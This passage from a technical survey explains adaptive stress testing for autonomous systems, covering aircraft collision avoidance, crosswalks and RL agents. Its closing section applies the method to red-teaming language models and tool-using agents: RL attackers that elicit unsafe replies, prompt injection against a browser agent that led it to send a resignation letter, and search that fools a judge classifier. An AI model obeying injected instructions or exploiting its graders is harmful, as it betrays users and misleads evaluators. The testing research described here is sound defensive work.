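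Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing keeps pace for all 50 steps, the penalty is 60, and the learner observes only the running total. The correct return is −65.3. If the wrapper wrongly reports "truncated", the learner subtracts the penalty of 60 and then adds its estimate for continuing from a total of 0, which already includes a future penalty of 60. The new estimate contains two penalties, a later one contains three, and without a discount the value falls without limit. A learner that also observes the time step avoids this loop, but it still adds an estimated value for a state with no steps left. No run ever continues from such a state, so no data can correct that estimate if it is wrong.

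Gymnasium's ready-made `TimeLimit` wrapper makes this mistake easy to make. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* describes it as issuing the "truncated" signal when a run exceeds its maximum number of steps. Because the wrapper sits outside the environment, an environment that calculates its own reward and relies on `TimeLimit` for the horizon receives no signal that time is up and never applies the penalty. Fifty steady steps then lose 5.3 points and three hesitations lose 7.2, so the recorded returns favour the run without a collision.

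It is safer to count the steps inside the environment:

```
steps      = steps + 1
time_up    = (steps >= HORIZON)
terminated = event or time_up
truncated  = false
add (HORIZON - steps) / HORIZON to the observation
```

"Truncated" is still the right flag when a run stops early for a practical reason, such as a limit on computing time. The learner should then receive no penalty and should estimate the reward it would have collected after the cut-off, which is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues used bootstrapping on a task with no time limit of its own. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

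### Why long horizons are hard

With a longer horizon, the learner can find slower failures, but it has a larger space to search. Going from 50 to 100 steps at the crossing squares the number of sequences, from 7·10²³ to 5·10⁴⁷. The penalty at the end then reflects twice as many disturbances, which makes it harder to tell which ones mattered. Each run also needs twice as many calls to Step, and replaying a run to reach a late state takes longer.

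Dividing the same period into shorter steps causes most of these difficulties without allowing the learner to find failures that happen later. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* tests this with a five-second run and a pedestrian who starts 6 metres back. The learner is not given the miss distance, and average behaviour does not cause a collision. With 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, a tree search found collisions but a neural network did not. With 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, neither found any in 100 iterations.

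Part of the explanation is that random pushes cancel out. If a search draws an independent acceleration with standard deviation $\sigma$ every $\Delta t$ seconds, the pedestrian's change in speed after $t$ seconds has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{t\,\Delta t}.$$

Halving the step reduces this by about 29%, so random exploration moves the pedestrian less far from her normal course.

### Go-Explore

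The third method in that experiment, Go-Explore, found collisions with both step lengths. Its inventors developed it for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to complete a long series of tasks before earning any reward. It keeps a pool of promising points, called *cells*, and starts each new run from one of them:

1. The search picks a cell at random, favouring cells with high estimated values and cells that it has seldom used.
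2. It returns to that cell by replaying the stored disturbances.
3. From there, it continues with random disturbances.
4. It adds every new cell it passes through to the pool. If it reaches a known cell with a better score than before, it replaces the stored path.

The original algorithm identifies a cell by a compressed description of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to treat the simulator as a black box, so they instead used the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. At the crossing, this gives three cells per step, or 150 for a 50-step horizon. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences but adds only three cells, which is probably a large part of why the method handles long horizons.

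The drawback is that very different situations share a cell. The cell "keeps pace at step 5" covers a pedestrian whose total is 0 and another whose total is 4. Without a miss distance, the score before a collision depends only on likelihood, so the pool may keep the harmless path and discard the dangerous one. The results show some loss of performance. With 50 steps, the tree search found likelier collisions than Go-Explore did.

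Go-Explore needs only the three basic functions, as long as Step accepts chosen disturbances and is deterministic. Saved states only make it faster to return to a cell. The evidence for Go-Explore's advantage is limited to 100 iterations of one crosswalk scene, and the other two methods might have succeeded with more iterations.

### Working backwards from a known failure

The backward algorithm starts with a complete path that ends in a failure. It trains a neural network from a point near the end of that path and moves the starting point back as the network improves.

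Suppose the known path at the crossing consists of three hesitations. Training starts after the second, at a total of 4, where one more hesitation causes a collision. Random draws produce that hesitation once in about 11 tries. Training then moves back to just after the first hesitation, at a total of 2. The network has already learned the last hesitation, so it only needs to discover the second. Finding all three this way takes about 33 tries on average, while drawing the whole sequence at random takes about 1,370.

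Koren and Kochenderfer used the algorithm as a second phase, after the tree search, the neural network or Go-Explore had found a collision. It found more likely collisions in every case, but its batches were ten times as large as those of the original searches, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra simulation.

The known failure can also come from a different simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched a simplified simulator that needs less compute, then used the backward algorithm to adapt the collision to a detailed simulator. Training started ten steps before the end and moved back four steps whenever it found a collision. If it moved back five times in a row without finding one, the search rejected the original collision as a product of the simplified simulator. Rejection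 often takes little compute because the first training runs last only about ten steps.

The researchers compared this with a direct search of the detailed simulator. The table gives the number of simulation steps before the first collision.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search | Backward, new network | Backward, network from the cheap search | Cheap steps used first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
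| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter on the car's measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Simple sensor noise instead of lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

In the third row, the backward algorithm with a new network saved 26,200 detailed steps but needed 112,000 fast, less detailed ones. It therefore saves time only if a detailed step takes more than about 4.3 times as long as a fast one. A realistic simulator easily meets this condition. In a final test on DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps and 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The paper reports no direct search in DriveSim for comparison, and it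 gives only one figure per method in the other tests, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Reusing the network from the low-compute search was fastest whenever it worked. In other trials, though, it found no failures where a new network did. The researchers suspect that the reused network had already settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying it first and starting again with a new network if it finds no failures.

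The wrapper must be able to start a run partway along a known path, from a saved state or by replay. With two simulators, the tester also has to translate the disturbances from one to the other. When the time steps differed, the researchers repeated each disturbance from the simulator that needed less compute five times. For the lidar, they set the sensor noise to zero and let the network learn how to use the noise.

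Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures that exist only in the detailed simulator. Training starts close to the failure path found in the less detailed simulator, though it can depart from it. If the real weakness is a sensor glitch that the less detailed simulator can't represent, a collision found there may lead the search in the wrong direction. SimFusion (2026) also pairs two simulators, but it doesn't carry a failure from one to the other.

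### States that people call dangerous

Another way to cope with a late reward is to give the learner a useful reward at every step. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label moments from simulated highway driving as dangerous or safe. They trained a neural network on the labels and used its predictions in the reward. At each step before the end of a run, the learner receives

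$$(1 - \sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the average predicted danger over several passes through the network, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those predictions, $\beta$ is a weight, and $h(s)$ is a hand-written measure based on the distance to the car ahead. When the network is unsure, the hand-written measure counts for more.

The learner chose among five actions for each of the eight vehicles nearest the car under test, which gives 390,625 combinations per step. Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the resulting collisions by the RSS driving rules. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe moments rose from 21% with the hand-written measure alone to 32% with the human labels.

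They also tried using the car's estimates of how much its choice of action mattered, which made little difference. Such estimates can miss the worst moments because, just before an unavoidable crash, every action is about equally bad, so the choice appears unimportant.

The method needs more from the wrapper than the other two do, because after every step the wrapper has to return the car's latest action and observation in the same form as the labelled examples. The reward also replaces the likelihood, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure. Because each dangerous moment adds to the score, the learner benefits from keeping the car in danger for as long as possible and causing the collision just before the horizon. The study aimed to find more dangerous failures and did not test whether the labels help with longer horizons.

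### Fewer decisions

The 2026 ship study avoids much of the difficulty by having the learner make fewer choices. The learner steers by waypoints, so the final reward is never more than ten decisions away, even on a long voyage. But the learner can't make sudden manoeuvres between waypoints, so the search can't find a collision that depends on a last-moment swerve, however long the run lasts.

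## How many failures do such searches find?

In the aircraft study, Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. They found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft. Every aircraft carried a copy of the system under test, the FAA's prototype binary of ACAS X.

Each search began from one fixed start and ran the simulator 2,000 times for two aircraft, or 1,000 times for three. The percentages are shares of starts from which a search found a failure, so 18% doesn't mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of flights, or even in 18% of runs from these starts. The two rates also don't show that three aircraft are harder to keep apart, because the starts came from different models, the three-aircraft searches were half as long, and a gap of seven could easily be due to chance with 100 encounters of each kind.

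### Against random sampling

Lee and colleagues also compared their tree search with plain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws every disturbance at random from the disturbance model. They gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop, because counting runs would ignore the extra work that tree search does. On 100 two-aircraft encounters, the tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit grew, while random sampling found none at any limit.

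When a search finds no near mid-air collision, Lee and colleagues say that either none is reachable from that start or the algorithm missed one. The rising count in the timed comparison suggests that some empty searches were misses. Therefore, at least 18 of the 100 two-aircraft starts can lead to a near mid-air collision under the pilot model, and it is unknown whether the other 82 can.

Random sampling is much worse than tree search at finding failures, but when it finds none, the result can be used to bound the probability of failure. If 2,000 independent random runs from one starting state produce no failure, the probability of failure from that state is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, provided that the disturbance model is right. A tree search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its runs are not a random sample.

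### What the developers learned

The researchers sorted the failures by hand and reported them to the ACAS X development team. Few of the failures had a single cause. In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacts to an instruction, so a pilot told to climb starts climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flies against the instruction and then obeys it. ACAS X resolved most cases of that kind, and generally failed only when a manoeuvre was very aggressive.

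The most useful discovery came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some of the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three flew at the same vertical rate and none moved out of the way.

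The developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and the teams responsible for ACAS X and its predecessor were both working on it. But the search found a real flaw without any access to the code, which is good evidence that the method works.

Other failures involved a design trade-off. ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then alert pilots more often in harmless encounters. The designers can't make that choice from a list of failures alone, because they also need to know how common each situation is.

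### ACAS X against its predecessor

ACAS X was designed to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), so its developers also wanted to know whether it failed anywhere that TCAS did not. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases with differential stress testing, which runs both systems on the same seeds. With the system under test in simulator 1 and the baseline in simulator 2, the return for a pair of runs is

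$$G = \sum_t \left(\log \rho_t^{(1)} + \log \rho_t^{(2)}\right) + B_1 - B_2,$$

where $\rho_t^{(1)}$ and $\rho_t^{(2)}$ are the transition likelihoods in the two simulators. $B_i$ is the bonus $R_E$ if simulator $i$ ends in a failure, and minus the miss distance if it doesn't. A simulator that finishes first adds nothing more while the other continues.

If the bonus $R_E$ is small, rewarding a wide miss by the baseline can rank a harmless case above a real failure. Suppose the aircraft pass 600 feet apart with ACAS X and 2,000 feet apart with TCAS. Leaving out the likelihoods, this harmless pair scores −600 + 2,000 = 1,400. A pair with a near mid-air collision under ACAS X and a miss of 800 feet under TCAS scores $R_E$ + 800, so it ranks higher only if $R_E$ exceeds 600.

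Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, with 3,000 runs for each, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from every encounter. They then swapped the two systems and searched again.

| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near mid-air collision | Starts that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 of 27,000 | 10 of 2,700 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 of 27,000 | 22 of 2,700 |

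The researchers were reassured that TCAS had 39% more failures, because earlier studies with random sampling had also found ACAS X safer. However, several paths from one start may be variations on a single failure, so the number of starts is a better basis for comparison. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, the starts would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 22 about 5% of the time. Large random simulations are much stronger evidence about overall risk. In those that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

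The differential search is more useful for showing where ACAS X, the safer system, does worse than TCAS. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft approach each other with vertical speeds above 70 feet per second. ACAS X tells both pilots to level off, but they cross in altitude before they can respond. It then strengthens its instructions in the original direction, which brings the aircraft back together. TCAS gives no instruction in the same encounter, and there is no near mid-air collision.

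The failures of TCAS look different. In one, the aircraft cross in altitude three times because TCAS reverses its instructions and the pilots respond too late each time. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X handles this encounter better because it tracks the other aircraft more accurately. Both systems work from altitudes rounded to 25 feet.

A company could use the same method to look for new faults in a software update, with the old version as the baseline. The two versions need interchangeable interfaces, as the two FAA binaries had.

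### Tree search and neural networks at the crosswalk

In the first car study, Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of calls to Step and the score of the best collision for each crosswalk arrangement. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Arrangement | Tree search, calls | Tree search, score | Network, calls | Network, score |
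|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m back | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did, but it needed 43% when the pedestrian started 4 metres back. Their tree-search figures are also inflated, because they multiplied the average over 100 searches by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. An average single search took 4.9 million calls with the pedestrian 2 metres back, 18,500 at 4 metres, and 16.1 million with two pedestrians. Compared with a single search, the network needed about a sixth as many calls in the first case and a sixteenth as many in the last, but 43 times as many with the pedestrian 4 metres back.

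Even these ratios compare different things. The tree search count stops at the first collision, while the network count covers training until the network settles on a solution. The network also received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car, whereas the tree search received no state.

The difference in scores is more convincing, since the network found a more likely collision every time. Sensor noise accounts for only part of the gap. With the noise set to zero, the tree search's best path with two pedestrians still scores −104, twice as far from zero as the network's. Koren and colleagues attribute the difference to the seeds. One seed fixes both pedestrians' movements, so the search can't keep a good movement for one while changing the other's.

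The easiest collision to find was also the most informative. The car ignores people until they step into the road, so a pedestrian who starts 4 metres back and keeps walking is already on course to be hit. Koren and colleagues recommend making the car account for people beyond the kerb. In the other two arrangements, the pedestrian was to blame and the collisions suggested no change to the car.

Koren and Kochenderfer trained a single recurrent network for all starts, and it settled on a solution after about 100 rounds of training, each with 500,000 simulator steps. Separate networks for 32 starts were still improving after 500 rounds. Those rounds were shared among the 32 networks, so the comparison is less one-sided than the totals suggest, with each separate network getting only about 16 rounds.

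The tree search's collisions had a better average score than those of the separate recurrent networks (−193 against −236), but the tree search found collisions from fewer starts (21 against 30). If the starts it missed were the hard ones, leaving them out improved its average.

### Searching only the starting conditions

In several recent methods, the tester chooses only the starting configuration, such as a parking layout or a robot's initial pose, and then lets the simulation run without interference. Initialize has to accept a starting state, but Step needs no disturbance from the search. These methods mostly test agents trained by reinforcement learning.

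The simplest search does not learn as it runs. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) introduces Prior Random Testing (PRT), in which the tester guesses which starts are hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting quickly. PRT tries starts near those values first and keeps each new test far from the earlier ones. Lin, Meng and Zheng tested it on well-trained agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and measured the average number of tests needed to find a first failure over 20 trials.

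| Task | Random testing | PRT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 658 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 567 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 |

On two of the four tasks, random testing beat every published method except PRT. Lin and colleagues explain that the other methods mostly follow the agent's own reward, which is uninformative when the agent is good. Every successful run with the pole, for example, earns exactly 500 points, even if the agent nearly failed.

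The guess was poor for the hill-climbing car. The researchers expected the middle of the valley to be the hardest place to start, but the failures were slightly to one side. A competing method, MDPFuzz, could follow low rewards to the failures and needed only 96 tests, not counting 2,000 preparatory runs.

PRT's advantage over random testing on the humanoid is less certain than the table suggests. The agent failed 112 of 100,000 random tests, or about one in 893, so it was probably bad luck that random testing needed 1,261. PRT saves 41% of the tests when compared with 893, instead of 58%.

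#### Predicting failures before running them

Another approach is to train a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts which starts will fail, and run the simulator only on the most likely ones. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains its surrogate on the log of the agent's training. The surrogate learns how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond, then predicts how a run would unfold from each candidate start. Earlier surrogates use only the start and whether the run passed or failed.

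Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 runs of the real simulator and counted the failures that were not already in the training log. The table gives averages over ten trials, using ten surrogates together and the best search algorithm for each.

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Best method without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
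| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The lead over the best other surrogate is statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. There, the starting pose largely decides whether the robot falls, so imagining the rest of the run adds little. (The column without a surrogate includes one method, INDAGO-Nexus, that does use a simpler predictor internally.)

The method requires a training log that records the observations, actions and rewards at every step. An agent's developers may have it, but an outside tester with a compiled binary usually won't. The log can also be out of date. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 parking starts with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

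*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, where the surrogate was trained on a different agent from the one under test. Their method, IRTest, retrains the surrogate on test results as they arrive. They measured the surrogate's *average precision*, which rises towards 1 as it ranks more failing starts above passing ones.

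After 150,000 tests, average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.16 in a game where three agents chase a fourth, from 0.12 to 0.59 in a navigation task, and from 0.18 to 0.27 for a two-legged walker. IRTest also had a higher failure rate than random testing, the only other method in that comparison. But the surrogate can become too selective. In the chasing game, with 5% of the tests chosen at random, the share of flagged starts that failed rose from 6% to 32%, while the share of failing starts that the surrogate flagged fell from 56% to 14%.

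For smaller budgets, IRTest combines three surrogates and adjusts only their weights. After 10,000 tests, this did better in all three tasks than retraining a single surrogate. The result is weaker than it looks because one surrogate had been trained on the agent under test. IRTest mostly learned to rely on that surrogate, which a tester facing an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have.

IRTest needs data from similar agents and the pass or fail result of each test. In two of the three tasks, it also needs the positions in the first five frames of a run, because the surrogate makes its prediction from them.

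None of these three studies compares its method with a step-by-step adversary, so their results can't show whether choosing the start is better than choosing the disturbances. Yang and colleagues cite the first crosswalk study but don't run its method. The two approaches can also find different failures. For example, a search over starts can't make the pedestrian hesitate halfway across unless the starting configuration includes her later movements.

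### A step-by-step adversary on the same budget

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway with one other vehicle. At each step, the search makes that vehicle change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. A collision counts as valid only if the other vehicle left the controller enough distance to react, so cutting in too closely earns a penalty instead of a bonus.

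Every method had a budget of 4,000 evaluations, and the researchers repeated each experiment at least ten times. With both controllers, two methods found fewer valid failures than the rest: choosing actions at random, and a reinforcement learner that earned the same reward for every collision, valid or not. The other three, from fewest valid failures to most, were:

1. A genetic algorithm, which evolves complete lists of actions fixed before the run.
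2. A reinforcement learner that earned the bonus only for valid collisions.
3. Dynasto, which runs that same learner for three-quarters of the budget, then replays its successful action lists from new starts.

Reacting step by step helped, since the learner with the validity rule beat the fixed lists. But the learner without that rule lost to them, so the reward mattered at least as much as the ability to react.

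Dynasto found 60% to 78% more valid failures than the step-by-step learner alone, depending on the controller and the comparison. Part of this gain may come from the wider range of starts, since the learner always began at 25 metres per second while the second phase tried speeds from 20 to 29. But a wider range wasn't enough by itself with one of the controllers, where neither changing the starts during training nor picking them at random afterwards clearly improved on the learner alone.

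This is the best available evidence on the question, but it doesn't test adaptive stress testing. The reward has no likelihood term, and the learner needs more access to the simulator than a seed-driven search does, because it reads both vehicles' positions and velocities and directly chooses the other vehicle's actions.

### Why find rates from different wrappers don't compare

Two of the 2026 studies test a simulated humanoid whose starting state has 47 numbers. Xu and colleagues' finished agent fell from 6.6% of the starts they reran. Lin and colleagues' agent fell in 0.11% of random tests, about one-sixtieth as often. The studies used different agents and different wrappers. Xu and colleagues disturbed the starting pose by up to 0.03 and required the robot to stay upright for 300 steps, while Lin and colleagues disturbed it by up to 0.01 and required 1,000 steps.

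Changing one line of the wrapper can affect a rate even more. At the crossing, lengthening the horizon from three steps to 50 raises the share of random runs that end in a collision from 0.13% to 89%.

The studies also calculate failure rates differently. The aircraft searches reported 18 failures from up to 200,000 runs, or 0.009%, while DreamTest found 14.5 parking failures in 50 runs, or 29%. This gap doesn't show that DreamTest is 3,000 times as good, because an AST search keeps running after its first failure to look for a likelier one, and reports only the likeliest it finds. The SimFusion search of Sorokin and colleagues returns every failing scenario it runs. The ferry study's 9% counts all the failing episodes within a single search.

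Many of the failures a search counts can be duplicates. On the camera-driving task, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the training log. Xu and colleagues treat two starts as the same if all their numbers agree to four decimal places, so starts that differ by slightly more count as separate failures even if the car leaves the road in the same way. Humeniuk and colleagues compare the last eight steps before the collision. They then group about 200 distinct failures per controller into about 12 patterns, and an engineer might reasonably report either number.

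Budgets are not uniform either. DreamTest's 50 runs exclude the 5,000 to 12,000 training episodes it learned from. The agent's developer already has those episodes, but anyone without them would have to produce them. Humeniuk and colleagues describe their budget as 4,000 steps in one place and 4,000 evaluations in another. These may differ, since a complete run can last 40 steps.

A tester choosing between two search methods should run both through the same wrapper, with the same starts, horizon and definition of failure. The tester should measure the budget in calls to Step, including those made in any preparatory runs, and run several independent searches with each method.

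## Can the same wrapper test language models and software agents?

A language model continues a text, and a software agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a search of a booking database or a command that sends an email. Either can be the system under test. The wrapper's functions serve the same purposes as before, but most of their inputs and outputs are now text.

| Part of the wrapper | Conversation with a model | Agent that uses tools |
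|---|---|---|
| Step | One message and the reply | One message or tool result, and the agent's next action |
| Disturbance | The user's message | The message, or the content of a web page, email or tool result |
| Transition likelihood | The probability a language model gives the message | The same, or a failure rate for the tool |
| Event indicator | A classifier that reads the reply | A check of the final state of the database or mailbox |
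| Miss distance | The classifier's score | The share of sub-tasks completed |
| Horizon | A limit on turns | A limit on turns or tool calls |

Language models work in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a message $a$ made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, written after the conversation $s$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

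Each token's probability is conditioned on all the text before it, so the sum doesn't rely on the independence assumption that causes problems with gusts and hesitations. State is also easier to save and restore, since a model that keeps only the conversation between calls can resume from any point if the wrapper resends the text. The tools may be harder to restore.

The business-workflow benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) allows at most 10 follow-up messages from the simulated user in each run. If a run stops because it reaches that limit, the benchmark records the limit as the reason. A tester can then distinguish an agent that ran out of turns from one that finished the job badly.

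### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing to language models directly. An adversary model and a "defender", the system under test, take turns continuing a harmless Reddit conversation for three rounds. The adversary's reward for a round is

$$R = \alpha\,u(s') + \zeta\,u(a, s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{n},$$

where $a$ is the adversary's text, $n$ its length in tokens and $s'$ the defender's reply. The score $u$ is the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and $p$ is the probability that the defender itself would have written $a$. In training, the adversary writes two versions of each message, the defender replies to both, and a preference-learning method moves the adversary towards the version with the higher reward.

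This reward trades likelihood against unsafety, so a very natural harmless exchange can outscore an awkward unsafe one, and the highest-scoring path isn't necessarily the most likely failure. Dividing by $n$ also removes the penalty for length. Ten tokens with a log-probability of −3 each score the same as 50 such tokens, although the shorter text is $e^{120}$ times as likely. The search therefore favours text whose tokens are likely on average.

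Hardy and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B as both adversary and defender. In the table, log perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower numbers mean more natural text.

| Source of the prompts | Log perplexity | Replies classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on a set of toxicity-testing prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 4.42 | 5.7% |
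| Prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untuned model | 3.07 | 2.6% |

According to the paper's summary, ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.1 times higher and its inputs are 2.1 times as likely, but these figures match comparisons with different rivals. The factor of 5.1 matches the comparison with the fine-tuned model, which had the second-highest success rate and whose prompts were slightly more natural than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter and refers to likelihood per token.

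The researchers also say that their method hardly changes perplexity relative to ordinary text from the model. But the gap of 0.6 makes a 20-token message about 160,000 times less likely.

A second experiment paired adversaries and defenders from four model families. Prompts from the adversary based on Mistral 7B led to average unsafety scores of 0.66 to 0.76 across the four defenders, while prompts from the one based on TinyLlama led to scores of 0.06 to 0.07. The score therefore depended almost entirely on which model wrote the prompt. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's training data had less safety filtering. Another explanation is that the defenders continued in the adversary's tone because none had received the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about which defender is safer, and the main comparison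 used only one random seed.

### Planners with failing sensors

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as drivers on a simulated highway. The model reads a description of the traffic and picks one of five actions, such as merging left or slowing down. The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only the description. It can make nine changes: remove one of four kinds of sensor data, add noise, shuffle the details, drop the worked examples, or set a cautious or an aggressive driving style. These combine into 240 prompts.

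The search samples five decisions for each prompt it tries and gives them an undesirability score $U$. Two versions of $U$ measure how much the five decisions disagree, and a third is the negative of the driving reward, so crashes raise it. The adversary's reward at each move is the change in $U$, and these rewards add up to the final value of $U$. The total therefore does not reflect how likely a sensor is to fail. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for unlikely failures. Without that penalty, the method is closer to falsification than to a search for the most likely failure.

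The researchers compared nearly complete searches with tree searches limited to about 60 of the 240 prompts. For searches that used one of the disagreement scores as $U$, the table shows the share of tried prompts that produced more than two different actions in five samples.

| Model | Nearly complete search | Limited, deep | Limited, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 63% | 61% |
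| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 20% | 20% |

The limited searches turned up about the same share of bad prompts as the whole space contains, so picking 60 prompts at random would probably have done as well. Chakraborty and colleagues nonetheless conclude that limited searches are efficient. The more useful result is that Qwen was far steadier than the other two models.

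Disagreement between a model's answers is also an imprecise sign of failure. A model may alternate between speeding up and slowing down when both are safe, and it can choose an action that leads to a crash five times out of five. In the researchers' tests, prompts selected with the crash-based score could cause crashes in continuous driving, though not consistently.

### Adversaries for agents that use tools

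Agents that read web pages and emails face *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in that material to divert the agent from its user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversary that the company trained by reinforcement learning against its own browser agent. While still reasoning, the adversary can send a candidate text to a simulator, which runs the agent on that text and returns the agent's complete reasoning and actions. The adversary can revise and retest the text several times before submitting a final version.

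This gives the learner far more than an event flag and a miss distance. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because success comes only after tens or even hundreds of agent steps. The company reports that the adversary found strategies that hadn't appeared in human testing, and says it retrained the agent on the results. In one demonstration, the agent sent a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The account gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how efficient the search was or how much the retraining helped.

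OpenAI doesn't mention a likelihood term, and it is reasonable to leave one out here. An attacker will use whatever text works, however odd, so attacks don't have a natural frequency the way gusts of wind do. A likelihood term makes more sense for failures that ordinary users could trigger by accident.

Other 2026 systems train the agent. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), an adversary writes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results, and learns jointly with the agent it attacks. Because both learn, unlike in AST, a fall in the adversary's success rate could mean that the agent has become stronger or the adversary weaker. *ToolHazard* (2026) trains only the agent. Its reward is success on the user's task minus success on the injected task, with equal weights, and check functions measure both. Reversing the sign would turn this into a reward for an adversary.

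For ordinary but difficult users, the closest counterpart to AST is StressSim. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for instructions that make a simulated customer hard to serve without changing what the customer wants. They use a genetic algorithm with 20 runs per task in place of reinforcement learning. The score for a run is

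$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1 - C),$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed sub-task $j$, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid. A valid customer supplies all the necessary information, behaves consistently and really pursues the goal. With $\beta = 5$, a valid run scores at least −1 and an invalid one at most −5, so no amount of agent failure can make an invalid conversation worth keeping. The validity check does some of the work of a likelihood, though it only separates plausible customers from implausible ones and can't rank them.

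The researchers used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and estimated the chance that an agent succeeds in all four of four valid runs. On the retail tasks, that chance fell from 32% to 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 30% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions found by searching against two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is another reason to run a new search for each system.

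On another benchmark, MultiWOZ, however, a hand-written customer who keeps asking for unavailable services lowered reliability more than StressSim's search did for all three agents tested. Sharma and colleagues say that this customer strayed from the goal more often. But with Gemini 3.8 Flash, it stayed valid in 98% of first attempts and cut the rate of four successes in a row to 16%, compared with 62% for StressSim.

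### Classifiers that the search can fool

Harmful text has no exact definition, unlike a near mid-air collision, so testers often use a *judge*, a language model that classifies the reply. The search is rewarded for any reply the judge flags, even when the judge is wrong. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a learned adversary asked a chat model whether a cat was a good friend. The model politely replied that cats can't be friends with people, and the judge put the probability that this was toxic at 0.9871.

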